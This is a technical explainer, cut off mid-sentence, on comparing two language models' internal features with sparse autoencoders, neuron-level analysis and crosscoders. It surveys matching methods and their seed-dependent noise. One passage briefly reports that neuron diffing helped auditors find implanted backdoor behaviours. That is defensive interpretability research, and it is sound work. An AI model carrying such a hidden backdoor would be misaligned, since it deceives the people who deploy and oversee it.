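# Crosscoders and Feature Matching: Comparing the Internal Features of Two Language Models

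## Features, sparse autoencoders and the comparison of two models

Model diffing is the comparison of the internals of two neural networks, most often a language model before and after further training. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced one tool for this, the crosscoder, which is a single dictionary of concepts trained on the internal states of both models at once. In an older method, researchers train a separate dictionary on each model and then look for entries that match. Researchers use these methods to find what the further training added or removed, and to test whether models trained entirely separately learn the same concepts.

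Both methods build on the sparse autoencoder, which in turn depends on an assumption about how networks store concepts.

### Activations, features and superposition

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of one, and predicts the next token. It does this through a stack of layers. At each layer the model computes a vector of numbers for each token, often several thousand of them, and this vector is the activation. In the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, the vector that runs from the first layer to the last is the residual stream. Each layer contains an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token at a time. Both read from the residual stream and add their output to it:

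$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The activation at any depth is therefore the model's initial encoding of the token plus everything the layers have added so far.

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in French". Researchers usually assume that each feature corresponds to a direction $\phi_i$ in the space of activations, so that an activation is roughly a weighted sum, $h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$, where $\alpha_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) treats this as a useful approximation. The approximation explains why simple linear classifiers can detect many concepts from activations, but it has known counterexamples, in which a model represents something along a curve or through several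 interacting directions.

Many neurons, the hidden units of the MLPs, are hard to interpret as single features because they respond to inputs with nothing obvious in common. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. The leading explanation has been superposition, in which the model represents many more features than its activations have dimensions. A space of $d$ dimensions can hold only $d$ exactly perpendicular directions but far more nearly perpendicular ones, and features along these directions rarely interfere if few are present on any one token. As a result, a single neuron takes part in many features. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, since they can also arise in a network that has enough neurons for all its features.

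Individual coordinates in the residual stream have no particular meaning, even without superposition, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match leaves the model's computation unchanged. The neurons in an MLP's hidden layer, however, are natural axes, because a nonlinear function acts on each one separately.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network designed to recover feature directions without labels. A researcher runs the language model over a large amount of text, records the activations at one point in the model, and trains the SAE to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. These entries are called latents, and there are usually several times as many of them as the activation has dimensions.

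The encoder first computes how active each latent is on the token:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\, h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}).$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent is either off or active to some positive degree. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

$$\hat h = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i z_i\, d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the decoder vector of latent $i$, the direction that this latent contributes. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small, on average over the recorded activations:

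$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to the latents' activations and so pushes most of them to zero; $\lambda$ sets its strength. Researchers really want to keep L0 low, the number of latents active on a token, but gradient descent can't reduce it directly. A tiny change in the weights almost never changes the count, so its gradient is almost always zero.

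The L1 penalty has two side effects. First, an SAE could halve every latent activation and double the length of every decoder vector, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction or making anything sparser. Researchers usually prevent this by fixing each decoder vector at length one. Second, the penalty causes shrinkage, which means it lowers a latent's activation even on tokens where the feature is clearly present.

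TopK SAEs remove the sparsity penalty, so it no longer shrinks the activations. They keep the $k$ largest latent activations on each token and set the rest to zero, so L0 is at most $k$, which is commonly between 32 and 150. A fixed $k$ is wasteful, though, because some tokens need fewer latents than others. BatchTopK instead selects the largest activations across a whole batch. With 1,000 tokens and $k = 50$, it keeps the 50,000 largest, so a full stop may get five latents while a technical term gets ninety. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this selection so that a text's latent activations don't depend on the other texts in the batch.

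Researchers judge an SAE partly by its fraction of variance explained (FVE),

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation and the sums run over tokens. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one no better than always guessing the average scores 0. An FVE of 0.8 leaves a fifth of the variation outside the dictionary, and whatever distinguishes two models may lie in that fifth. Another common check is the share of dead latents, which never or almost never activate and so waste capacity. In a poorly tuned SAE they can make up 10 to 50 per cent of the dictionary.

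To label a trained latent, researchers collect the passages on which it is most active and have a language model write a short description of what they share. This label is based on correlation, so researchers should then test it causally. One such test is steering, in which a researcher adds a multiple of the latent's decoder vector to the model's activation, or subtracts it, while the model runs and observes how the output changes. If adding the decoder vector of a latent labeled "French" makes the model switch to French and changes little else, that is some evidence that the label is correct.

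A latent with a good label can fail to activate even when the concept is present in the model. "A is for Absorption" describes an effect called absorption, in which a latent for words beginning with S fails to activate on "short" because a more specific latent for that word includes part of its direction. Dictionaries also vary with the random seed used in training, which makes it harder to match two of them.

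### From similarity scores to a list of differences

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning trains the model further for a narrower purpose. A chat-tuned model is a base model fine-tuned to answer as an assistant, typically first on example conversations and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred answers.

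Benchmarks compare such models by their output, so models with equal scores may work differently inside. For example, Barez and colleagues describe how small networks learning modular arithmetic first memorise the training examples, then slowly form a general algorithm while accuracy on new examples stays near chance for a long time. Two snapshots from that period can have the same scores but different internal computations. The same problem arises with unlearning, which is fine-tuning to delete hazardous knowledge, because a model that suppresses the knowledge would fail the same test as a model that has lost it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined public models that had gone through unlearning and found that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge without removing it.

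Methods for comparing whole representations are much older than SAEs. Canonical correlation analysis, which Raghu and colleagues adapted to neural networks in 2017 as SVCCA, takes the activations of both models on the same inputs. It finds the pair of directions, one in each model, along which the activations are most correlated, then the next such pair, and so on. The average correlation is the measure of similarity. Model stitching, which dates from 2015, runs an input through the early layers of one network, passes the result through a translation layer, and feeds the output into the later layers of another network. If the hybrid performs almost as well as an intact network, the two representations are compatible.

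These methods produce a similarity score. Nobody can tell from a score of 0.97 whether the remaining 0.03 is noise or a new tendency to flatter the user, and a change confined to a handful of features would barely move the average. Lindsey and colleagues also point out that SVCCA ignores any linear change of coordinates but not differences in how models superpose their features, so two models with the same features packed differently could come out as dissimilar. Barez and colleagues add that recent studies have found results from similarity metrics to be fragile.

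As far as Lindsey and colleagues know, OpenAI's Clarity team first formulated the problem of model diffing in 2018. The aim was to list the actual differences between models, by analogy with software. Programmers reviewing a change to a large program use a tool that shows them which lines differ, and check those lines instead of rereading the whole program. Similarly, if a company has already examined and deployed one model, a safety review of the next version might concentrate on what has changed. Chris Olah, a member of the team, presented this as a safety strategy at a workshop in Iceland in 2019.

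Fine-tuned models are the natural first subjects for diffing because companies deploy them widely and many theoretical arguments about dangerous AI concern fine-tuning, especially by reinforcement learning. Several earlier results had also suggested that fine-tuning leaves most of a model's structure in place, which gives some hope that the list of differences will be short. But a network has no lines of code to compare. Fine-tuning can shift billions of weights by small amounts, and a list of those shifts would be useless to a reviewer, so diffing needs units that a person can read.

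### Are learned dictionaries necessary?

SAEs and crosscoders supply such units on the assumption that the network's own units are too tangled to use. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a former member of the Clarity team now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this assumption rests on a misreading. One famous polysemantic neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape that both share. Almost all of the model's last layer once looked uninterpretable. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, Cammarata finds 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons there easy to interpret.

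The essay reports a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate poles. In the audit, roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main function, about 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, but it studied a different model with weaker tools. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the figures depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as "one thing".

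The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), makes a firmer case. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many MLP blocks. Zeroing the weakest 92.2 per cent of expert neuron activations on each pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents then wrote descriptions of individual neurons, and a judge model given only a neuron's description could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because random text seldom resembles what a neuron responds to. A harder test is to simulate the neuron's activations from its description. For strong activations, the simulation reversed 73 per cent of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

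Other groups have found support for using neurons as the units of analysis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs, and that about a hundred of them are enough to control subject-verb agreement. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, studied transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries that predict an MLP's output from its input. In late layers, a substantial fraction of the active latents were essentially single neurons, and the other latents varied more from one training run to the next. Dictionary training may therefore be most reproducible for the latents that single neurons already provide.

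Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, define a neuron's meaning by what it adds to the output as well as by what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on a prompt asking who wrote the fourth Gospel. The prompts are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" to the output in both cases. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

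The objections concern scale and how much of a model such readings cover. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss and measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent as models grow from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each neuron were perfectly legible, the full account of a single token could still be far too long to read. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of top models' workings, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Cammarata accepts that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons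 matter.

If individual neurons are good units of analysis, comparing a fine-tuned model with its base becomes much simpler. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and normally keeps its architecture, so each neuron has an obvious counterpart and researchers can compare the two directly. They don't need to train a dictionary, so they avoid the errors that training one introduces. Shone and Dunlap made this comparison on models with implanted behaviours, such as backdoors, and it helped an auditor find those behaviours. They also found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had from pretraining, which suggests that the differences may lie more in when existing units fire than in new units.

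The approach is more limited than a crosscoder. It covers only the MLPs, whereas a dictionary on the residual stream also captures what attention adds, and a concept carried by a combination of neurons would appear as scattered small changes. If two models were pretrained separately, neuron 2,760 in one has no particular relation to neuron 2,760 in the other, even if each is easy to interpret. To compare the models, a researcher still has to work out which units correspond.

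## Matching features between separately trained autoencoders

The simplest way to find corresponding features in two models is to train one SAE on each model and pair the latents afterwards. This can be done by running both models on the same text and comparing when the latents fire. If two latents fire on the same tokens, and are strongest on the same ones, they probably respond to the same property of the input. Their decoder vectors can't be compared directly, because the two models' activations may have different numbers of dimensions. Even if the numbers match, a direction in one model's residual stream has no fixed counterpart in the other's, just as a neuron doesn't.

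### Pairing latents by their activations

A researcher runs both models on the same text, records every latent's activation on every token, and computes the Pearson correlation between each latent of model A and each latent of model B:

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\sum_t (z^A_{i,t}-\bar z^A_i)(z^B_{j,t}-\bar z^B_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (z^A_{i,t}-\bar z^A_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (z^B_{j,t}-\bar z^B_j)^2}}, \qquad \rho_i^{A\to B} = \max_j r_{ij}.$$

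Here $z^A_{i,t}$ is the activation of latent $i$ of model A on token $t$, and $\bar z^A_i$ is its average over all tokens. Latent $i$ has maximum pairwise Pearson correlation $\rho_i^{A\to B}$, and its partner is the latent of model B that attains this maximum.

Suppose the text is the five tokens "my cat saw your dog", and latent $a$ of model A has two candidate partners in model B:

| Latent | my | cat | saw | your | dog | Average |
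|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ (model A) | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| $b_1$ (model B) | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| $b_2$ (model B) | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After subtracting the averages, $a$ becomes (−1, 2, −1, −1, 1) and $b_1$ becomes (−2, 4, −2, −1, 1). Their products sum to 14 and their squares to 8 and 26, so the correlation is $14/\sqrt{8 \times 26} \approx 0.97$. The same calculation for $b_2$ gives $-5/\sqrt{8 \times 20} \approx -0.40$, so the partner of $a$ is $b_1$. Although $b_1$ is about twice as strong as $a$, this doesn't affect the match because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

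Matching by maximum correlation is not symmetric, since the best partner of $a$ may be $b_1$ while the best partner of $b_1$ is another latent of model A. The method also requires both models to tokenize text the same way, because it computes correlations over a shared list of tokens.

### Two studies from 2024

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, used this measure to test whether models of different architectures learn the same features. They compared Pythia-160M, a small transformer, with a 130-million-parameter Mamba, which has no attention and instead carries information from token to token in a running state. The two models share a tokenizer and training text. Wang and colleagues trained a separate SAE with 24,576 latents on the residual stream after each block, 12 in Pythia and 24 in Mamba, and ran the SAEs on one million tokens of web text. For each Pythia latent,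 they searched all of Mamba's latents for the best match.

The average score between Pythia and Mamba was 0.74, and more than 30 per cent of Pythia's latents had a partner with a correlation above 0.95. In three controls, matching individual neurons instead of latents gave almost no similarity, matching Pythia with a second Pythia trained from a different random seed gave an average of 0.76, and matching two sets of SAEs trained on the same Pythia gave 0.81. Changing the architecture lowered the average by only 0.02 more than changing the model's seed did, and most of the shortfall from 1 was present even when the model stayed the same. The true effect of the architecture may be a little larger, because Mamba has twice as many layers. Each Pythia latent had about 590,000 candidates in Mamba and about 295,000 in the second Pythia, and a maximum over more candidates tends to be larger.

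Matched latents also tended to be at similar relative depths in the two models. A latent in layer 3 of Pythia's 12 was most likely to have its match around layer 6 of Mamba's 24.

Wang and colleagues inspected the pairs and found that correlations near 1 mostly belonged to very simple latents, which fire on one particular token, prefix or punctuation mark. Pairs for more complex concepts usually scored between 0.3 and 0.8, and the two latents often shared a theme but responded most strongly to different examples. Latents scoring below about 0.2 were mostly uninterpretable. A score of 0.5 can therefore mean a good match for a complex concept or a poor match for a simple one. To deal with this, they subtracted each latent's score against the second Pythia from its score against Mamba. The difference was close to zero for more than 60 per cent of latents, and between −0.22 and 0.14 for 90 per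 cent.

High correlations don't show whether two models also arrange their concepts alike, for example with the months close together and far from the emotions. To test this, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, paired each latent with its most correlated latent in the other model and discarded pairs they considered poor. They then reordered the two decoder matrices so that each pair occupied the same row in both, and compared the matrices using SVCCA and representational similarity analysis (RSA). RSA measures the distance between every two latents within each model and checks whether the distances rank similarly in both. Rotating one of the spaces changes neither measure, so the models' different coordinate systems don't affect the results. As a baseline, Lan and colleagues shuffled the pairs at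 random.

Between layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, against 0.009 for shuffled pairs. The RSA score was 0.195, against almost exactly zero for shuffled pairs. Unlike RSA, SVCCA is unaffected by linear stretching of the space, so the two arrangements seem to agree up to a linear map but differ considerably in their distances. Middle layers were the most alike. Groups of latents for a single topic also matched. In Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, 24 pairs for words about emotions scored 0.83 on SVCCA, against 0.15 when shuffled.

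These scores describe only the pairs that survived filtering, typically about 20 per cent. Lan and colleagues therefore claim a weak form of universality, in which only some regions of the two spaces match. The unmatched regions could reflect real differences between the models or failures of the SAEs, and later work suggests that the SAEs cause much of the mismatch.

### Two SAEs of the same model also disagree

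Some early reports found that more than 90 per cent of latents recurred when researchers retrained an SAE on GPT-2 with a new random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found far less agreement with larger dictionaries and the newer TopK design. They trained pairs of SAEs on the same model with the same data in the same order, varying only the seed. Because both SAEs describe the same activations, they could compare the weights directly. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner whether they matched encoder or decoder vectors, and if both similarities were at least 0.7.

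By this definition, the two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their latents in Pythia-160M and 30 per cent in Llama 3 8B. Among nine SAEs of the Pythia model, about 35 per cent of the latents in any one had no match in the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and an automatic description predicted its activity well, but its cosine similarity with its closest counterpart was about 0.10. An interpretable latent with no match in another model is therefore weak evidence that the models differ, because it might also have no match in a second SAE of its own model.

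Two papers estimate how often a given latent recurs. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) uses 96 SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari et al., 2026) uses three SAEs trained on Pythia-70M at each of three sparsity levels. Both papers count two latents as a match when their decoder vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The table lists their results alongside those for Pythia-160M and Llama 3 8B.

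| Model | Latents in the SAE | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | match in a second run | 42% of latents |
| Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | match in a second run | 30% of latents |
| GPT-2 | 16,384 ($k = 64$) | match in each of 95 other runs | about 75% of runs, for the average latent |
| Pythia-70M | 8,192 ($k = 64$) | match in both other runs | 64% of latents |
| Pythia-70M | 8,192 ($k = 128$) | match in both other runs | 56% of latents |
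| Pythia-70M | 8,192 ($k = 256$) | match in both other runs | 3% of latents |

These figures are a noise floor for any comparison of two models, and the floor varies widely with the settings. In the last row, most of the dictionary was dead, but even among the live latents only about 16 per cent were stable. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as the dictionary grows or $k$ rises, and increases with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs. Each study therefore has to measure its own floor by training a second SAE on one of the models and matching it to the first with the same method. If 42 per cent of latents recur across seeds and 38 per cent recur across models, only the four-point gap needs to be explained by differences between the models.

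The loss may be less serious than it looks from the percentages. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable latents barely harmed the reconstruction, even when they removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. The unstable latents also spanned much the same lower-dimensional region of the activation space in every run, so two SAEs can divide the same region into different latents. Unmatched latents in two models might also come from dividing equivalent regions differently, though nobody can establish that from the pairing alone.

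Training many SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues looked for signs of a latent's stability within a single run. The best sign was crowding, the average similarity between a latent's decoder vector and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowded latents recurred more often than isolated ones. Matched latents also fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, so the matches weren't only due to nearby vectors passing the threshold by chance. Before looking for differences between models, a researcher could use such a score to set aside the latents that would probably vanish with another seed.

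Starting SAEs from the same random seed can hide how much their features would differ if only the seed changed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. They suspect this explains another group's success in matching latents between adjacent layers. Lan and colleagues used Gemma Scope SAEs to compare Gemma-2-9B with its chat-tuned version, so some of the agreement they found may also come from the shared seed.

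### Choices that inflate the number of matches

When each latent in one model is paired with its most correlated latent in the other, many may share the same partner. In one comparison of Pythia-70M with Pythia-160M, Lan and colleagues had 23,600 pairs left after removing latents for punctuation and similar tokens. When they also required each partner to be unique, 7,553 pairs remained, or 23 per cent of the dictionary. A study that reports only each latent's best correlation would count all 23,600 pairs, even though dozens of them might share a single broad latent in the other model.

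Filtering raises the similarity score of the pairs that remain. Lan and colleagues removed pairs whose latents fire on punctuation, spaces or padding, because such latents may correlate even when they are unrelated. For example, one might fire on the exclamation mark after a name and the other on the exclamation mark after a food. In a test with two SAEs of the same small model, this filter raised the SVCCA score from 0.73 to 0.94. The higher score is a fair measure of the pairs kept, but it doesn't cover the latents removed.

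The score also depends on how well the SAEs are trained. Two SAEs of the same Pythia-70M that differed only in seed had an average SVCCA score of 0.376 at matching layers, well below the 0.70 for two different Gemma models. Lan and colleagues attribute the low score to training on only 100 million tokens, compared with about 8 billion for the public Pythia SAEs. A low score between two models may therefore be due only to undertrained SAEs.

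Latents tied to single tokens also inflate the count. If two models process the same text, their latents for the word "the" will correlate almost perfectly, whatever the models do with that information. Earlier research had found that SAEs trained on a transformer with random weights also produce interpretable latents, mostly for single tokens, so a match between such latents need not reflect anything the models learned. Lan and colleagues checked for this by matching a trained Pythia-70M with a randomised copy. Both similarity scores were very low, which suggests that the text alone can't explain their main results. The share of pairs that survived, about 1 per cent, is less informative because only 2 to 4 per cent survived with their own SAEs even when both models were trained.

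### Splitting, absorption and the meaning of "the same latent"

One-to-one pairing assumes that both dictionaries divide concepts in the same way. Often one SAE has a single latent for dates while the other has a separate latent for each month, which is known as feature splitting. Absorption, in which a specific latent fires in place of a general one on some tokens, also makes latents harder to pair. If it happens in only one SAE, the two general latents will fire on different tokens and their correlation will drop.

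Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that activations are built from a fixed set of atomic features and that larger SAEs recover more of them, starting with the most common. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70 per cent of the latents in SAEs of size 4,096 had matches in every larger SAE. In some hierarchies, a general latent disappeared as the dictionary grew and then returned in still larger ones, so feature splitting need not be permanent. It isn't known whether the theory carries over to the internal chatbot activations that model diffing uses, but if it does, larger dictionaries with suitable sparsity should make matching easier. Paulo and Belrose, however, found that SAEs trained with different seeds matched less well when their dictionaries were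 larger. The two results may be compatible, since a larger dictionary can keep the common features and fill the added space with rare ones that differ from run to run.

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, start from the observation that "the same" can mean several things. They define three measures of similarity for latents $j$ and $k$ of two SAEs trained at the same place in one model:

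- Decoder similarity is the cosine between the decoder vectors, $d_j \cdot d_k$ when both have length one.
- Activation similarity is $\rho_{jk} = \mathbb{E}[z_j z_k] / \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[z_j^2]\,\mathbb{E}[z_k^2]}$, where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the text. It resembles the Pearson correlation but does not subtract the averages.
- Causal similarity compares what happens to the model's output when one removes each latent's contribution from the activation.

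Decoder and activation similarity can disagree completely. Two latents can have identical decoder vectors and never fire on the same token, or always fire together and point in perpendicular directions. Causal similarity depends on both. If the output changes in proportion to the activation, through a fixed matrix $J$, then

$$s^{\text{causal}}_{jk} = \rho_{jk} \cdot \cos(J d_j,\, J d_k).$$

The cosine is at most 1, so causal similarity cannot exceed activation similarity. Latents that rarely fire together can't have the same effect on the output in this sense, but latents with highly correlated activations may still have different effects. The formula is approximate in a real model because the output is not a linear function of the activation.

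The second part of the proposal replaces the yes-or-no match with a graded one. Each latent gets a weight equal to its share of the dictionary's total activation energy, meaning its average squared activation divided by the sum over all latents. Call these weights $a_j$ in one SAE and $b_k$ in the other. A transport plan $P$ then states how much of the weight of latent $j$ goes to latent $k$. All the weight must leave one side and arrive at the other, so

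$$\sum_k P_{jk} = a_j, \qquad \sum_j P_{jk} = b_k.$$

Among the plans that satisfy this, the method picks the one that minimizes $\sum_{jk} P_{jk}\, c_{jk}$ plus a small penalty that spreads the weight out, where $c_{jk} = 2(1-\rho_{jk})$. Moving weight between latents that fire together adds little to the sum. The fraction $P_{jk}/a_j$ measures how much of latent $j$ corresponds to latent $k$.

The transport plan helps when a latent splits. If the second SAE divides a latent into $n$ equal parts that fire on separate tokens, the original latent's activation similarity with each part is $\sqrt{1/n}$. For three parts that is 0.58, so a threshold of 0.7 would leave the original latent unmatched, even though the three parts together represent everything it did. The transport plan instead assigns a third of the latent's weight to each part. In a similar idealised model of absorption, the fraction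 of the general latent's weight assigned to the specific latent equals the share of the general latent's energy that the specific latent took over.

Real dictionaries are messier, because the plan must divide the same weight among all latents. In SAEs of a tiny language model trained on children's stories, Suvorikova and colleagues examined two latents that both fired on "mom", "dad" and "my". The plan moved 98.75 per cent of the first latent's weight to the second, but the weight moved made up only 54.76 per cent of the second latent's total. The first latent is almost contained in the second, which also responds to other things. A one-to-one matching would record only that the two are paired.

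Rare or weak latents caused a disproportionate amount of the disagreement between seeds. In larger models, including GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, these latents held about 10 per cent of the energy but accounted for 28 to 40 per cent of the total disagreement. This is a problem for model diffing if the behaviour of interest is rare, since its latents will probably be among the least reproducible.

The result also depends on the text and on the strength of the spreading penalty. Suvorikova and colleagues stress that a large fraction does not prove that two latents mean the same thing. The activation version needs only the latents' activations on a common text, so it should extend to two models with the same tokenizer, but all their experiments compare SAEs of a single model.

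### Using one dictionary on both models

Researchers can avoid pairing features by applying one SAE to both models. This is easiest when one model is a fine-tuned version of the other, because their activations have the same length and the directions often keep their meaning. For example, a researcher can feed a chat model's activations into the base model's SAE and check how well it reconstructs them. Because the same latents are used for both models, the researcher can also easily see which ones fire more or less often in the chat model.

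Connor Kissane and colleagues concluded in 2024 that SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models. The results of Lan and colleagues are consistent with this. They paired latents from separate SAEs of the first Gemma 2B model and its chat-tuned version, rather than training a common dictionary. About half of the pairs remained after filtering, far more than in most of their comparisons, and the SVCCA score was 0.84.

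Successful transfer shows that the base model's dictionary still describes most of the chat model's activations. It can't show what is new in the chat model, because the dictionary has no latent for a concept that the base model's SAE never learned. Such a concept ends up in the reconstruction error or is spread over several unrelated latents. Training a second SAE on the chat model would supply the missing latents, but they would again have to be matched between two dictionaries. If the second SAE is also trained on different text, such as conversations instead of web pages, some differences between the dictionaries will come from the data. Lan and colleagues saw this when they compared SAEs that were trained on different text but for the same model, Pythia-70M, and less than 5 per cent of pairs passed the filters.

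For models with different activation spaces, a researcher can train a map between them. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, did this for pairs of models from the same family. An affine map, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector, turns the larger model's activation $h_B$ into an estimate of the smaller model's activation, and a second map goes the other way:

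$$h_A \approx P_\downarrow h_B + b_\downarrow, \qquad h_B \approx P_\uparrow h_A + b_\uparrow.$$

The training loss penalises errors in both maps, and also penalises the difference between an activation and the result of sending it to the other model and back. To use the smaller model's SAE on the larger model, one maps the activation down, applies the SAE, and maps the reconstruction up. Since both maps are affine, these three steps amount to a single new SAE for the larger model, with

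$$W'_{\mathrm{enc}} = W_{\mathrm{enc}} P_\downarrow, \quad b'_{\mathrm{enc}} = W_{\mathrm{enc}} b_\downarrow + b_{\mathrm{enc}}, \quad d'_i = P_\uparrow d_i, \quad b'_{\mathrm{dec}} = P_\uparrow b_{\mathrm{dec}} + b_\uparrow.$$

Each latent thus keeps its identity and gets a decoder vector $d'_i$ in the other model.

The transferred SAEs worked only moderately well. FVE fell from 0.83 on the original model to 0.48 on the larger one for the Pythia pair, from 0.89 to 0.61 for GPT-2, and from 0.79 to 0.58 for Gemma 2. One reason is that the larger model's activations have more dimensions. Gemma-2-2B has activations of length 2,304 and Gemma-2-9B of length 3,584, so the transferred latents can detect and write only within a 2,304-dimensional subspace of the larger space, and they miss any feature outside it. In the Pythia pair, however, further training brought the transferred SAE to a high FVE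 with 30 to 50 per cent less computation than a new SAE needed.

Chen and colleagues also examined which latents transfer well. They had a language model rewrite sentences to keep the grammar but change the content. They called a latent structural if it fired on every version of a sentence and semantic otherwise. To measure transfer, they correlated each latent's estimated contribution to next-token prediction in one model with its estimated contribution in the other. Structural latents transferred fairly consistently, whereas semantic latents tended to transfer either very well or very badly. This may mean that larger models use their additional dimensions mostly for more specific concepts.

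Steering results were similarly uneven. Chen and colleagues computed steering vectors that made Gemma-2-2B answer in another language, then transferred them to Gemma-2-9B. The transferred German vector worked in 83 per cent of responses, compared with 85 per cent for a vector computed in the larger model itself. For Greek, the figures were 4 and 87 per cent. Common languages tended to transfer better. For French, oddly, the transferred vector did much better than the larger model's own, 69 against 9 per cent, so the comparison is noisy even with the larger model's own vectors as the baseline.

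A latent that transfers badly may reflect a real difference between the models, and a later method uses this idea to score how exclusive a latent is to one model. But poor transfer can also come from a flaw in the map. Chen and colleagues trained their map on ordinary web text, which lacks the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation, and they think this may explain why vectors for following instructions transferred poorly between chat models. They also tested only models that share a tokenizer. A crosscoder needs no separate map or pairing step because it learns one set of latents for both models.

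## How a crosscoder is built, trained and read

A crosscoder learns from pairs of activations. A researcher runs the same text through both models and records each model's activation for every token at a chosen layer. The crosscoder then learns a single dictionary of latents that reconstructs both activations. Each latent has one activation shared by both models, and only its decoder vectors can differ between them, so the models' features don't need to be matched afterwards.

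### From two activations to one set of latents

Researchers usually take activations from the residual stream near the middle of the models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) chose layer 13 of 26 for Gemma 2 2B because they expected the richest representations there (*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*). The two models' tokens have to correspond one to one, so models with different tokenizers need an extra alignment step.

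The next step is to scale the activations. If model A's activations are much longer vectors than model B's, errors on model A will dominate the loss and the crosscoder will mostly learn to reconstruct model A. The code that Connor Kissane and colleagues published for their open crosscoder, *crosscoder model diff replication*, avoids this by multiplying all of a model's activations by one number,

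$$s = \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\text{average of } \lVert h \rVert},$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $\lVert h \rVert$ is the length of an activation. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so the average length becomes 48 in both the base and the chat model. Directions stay the same, as do the relative sizes of activations within each model. Anyone who later applies the crosscoder to new text has to scale the activations in the same way. The code also discards the special token that opens each text, because its activation tends to be abnormally large.

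The encoder reads both scaled activations and adds their contributions together:

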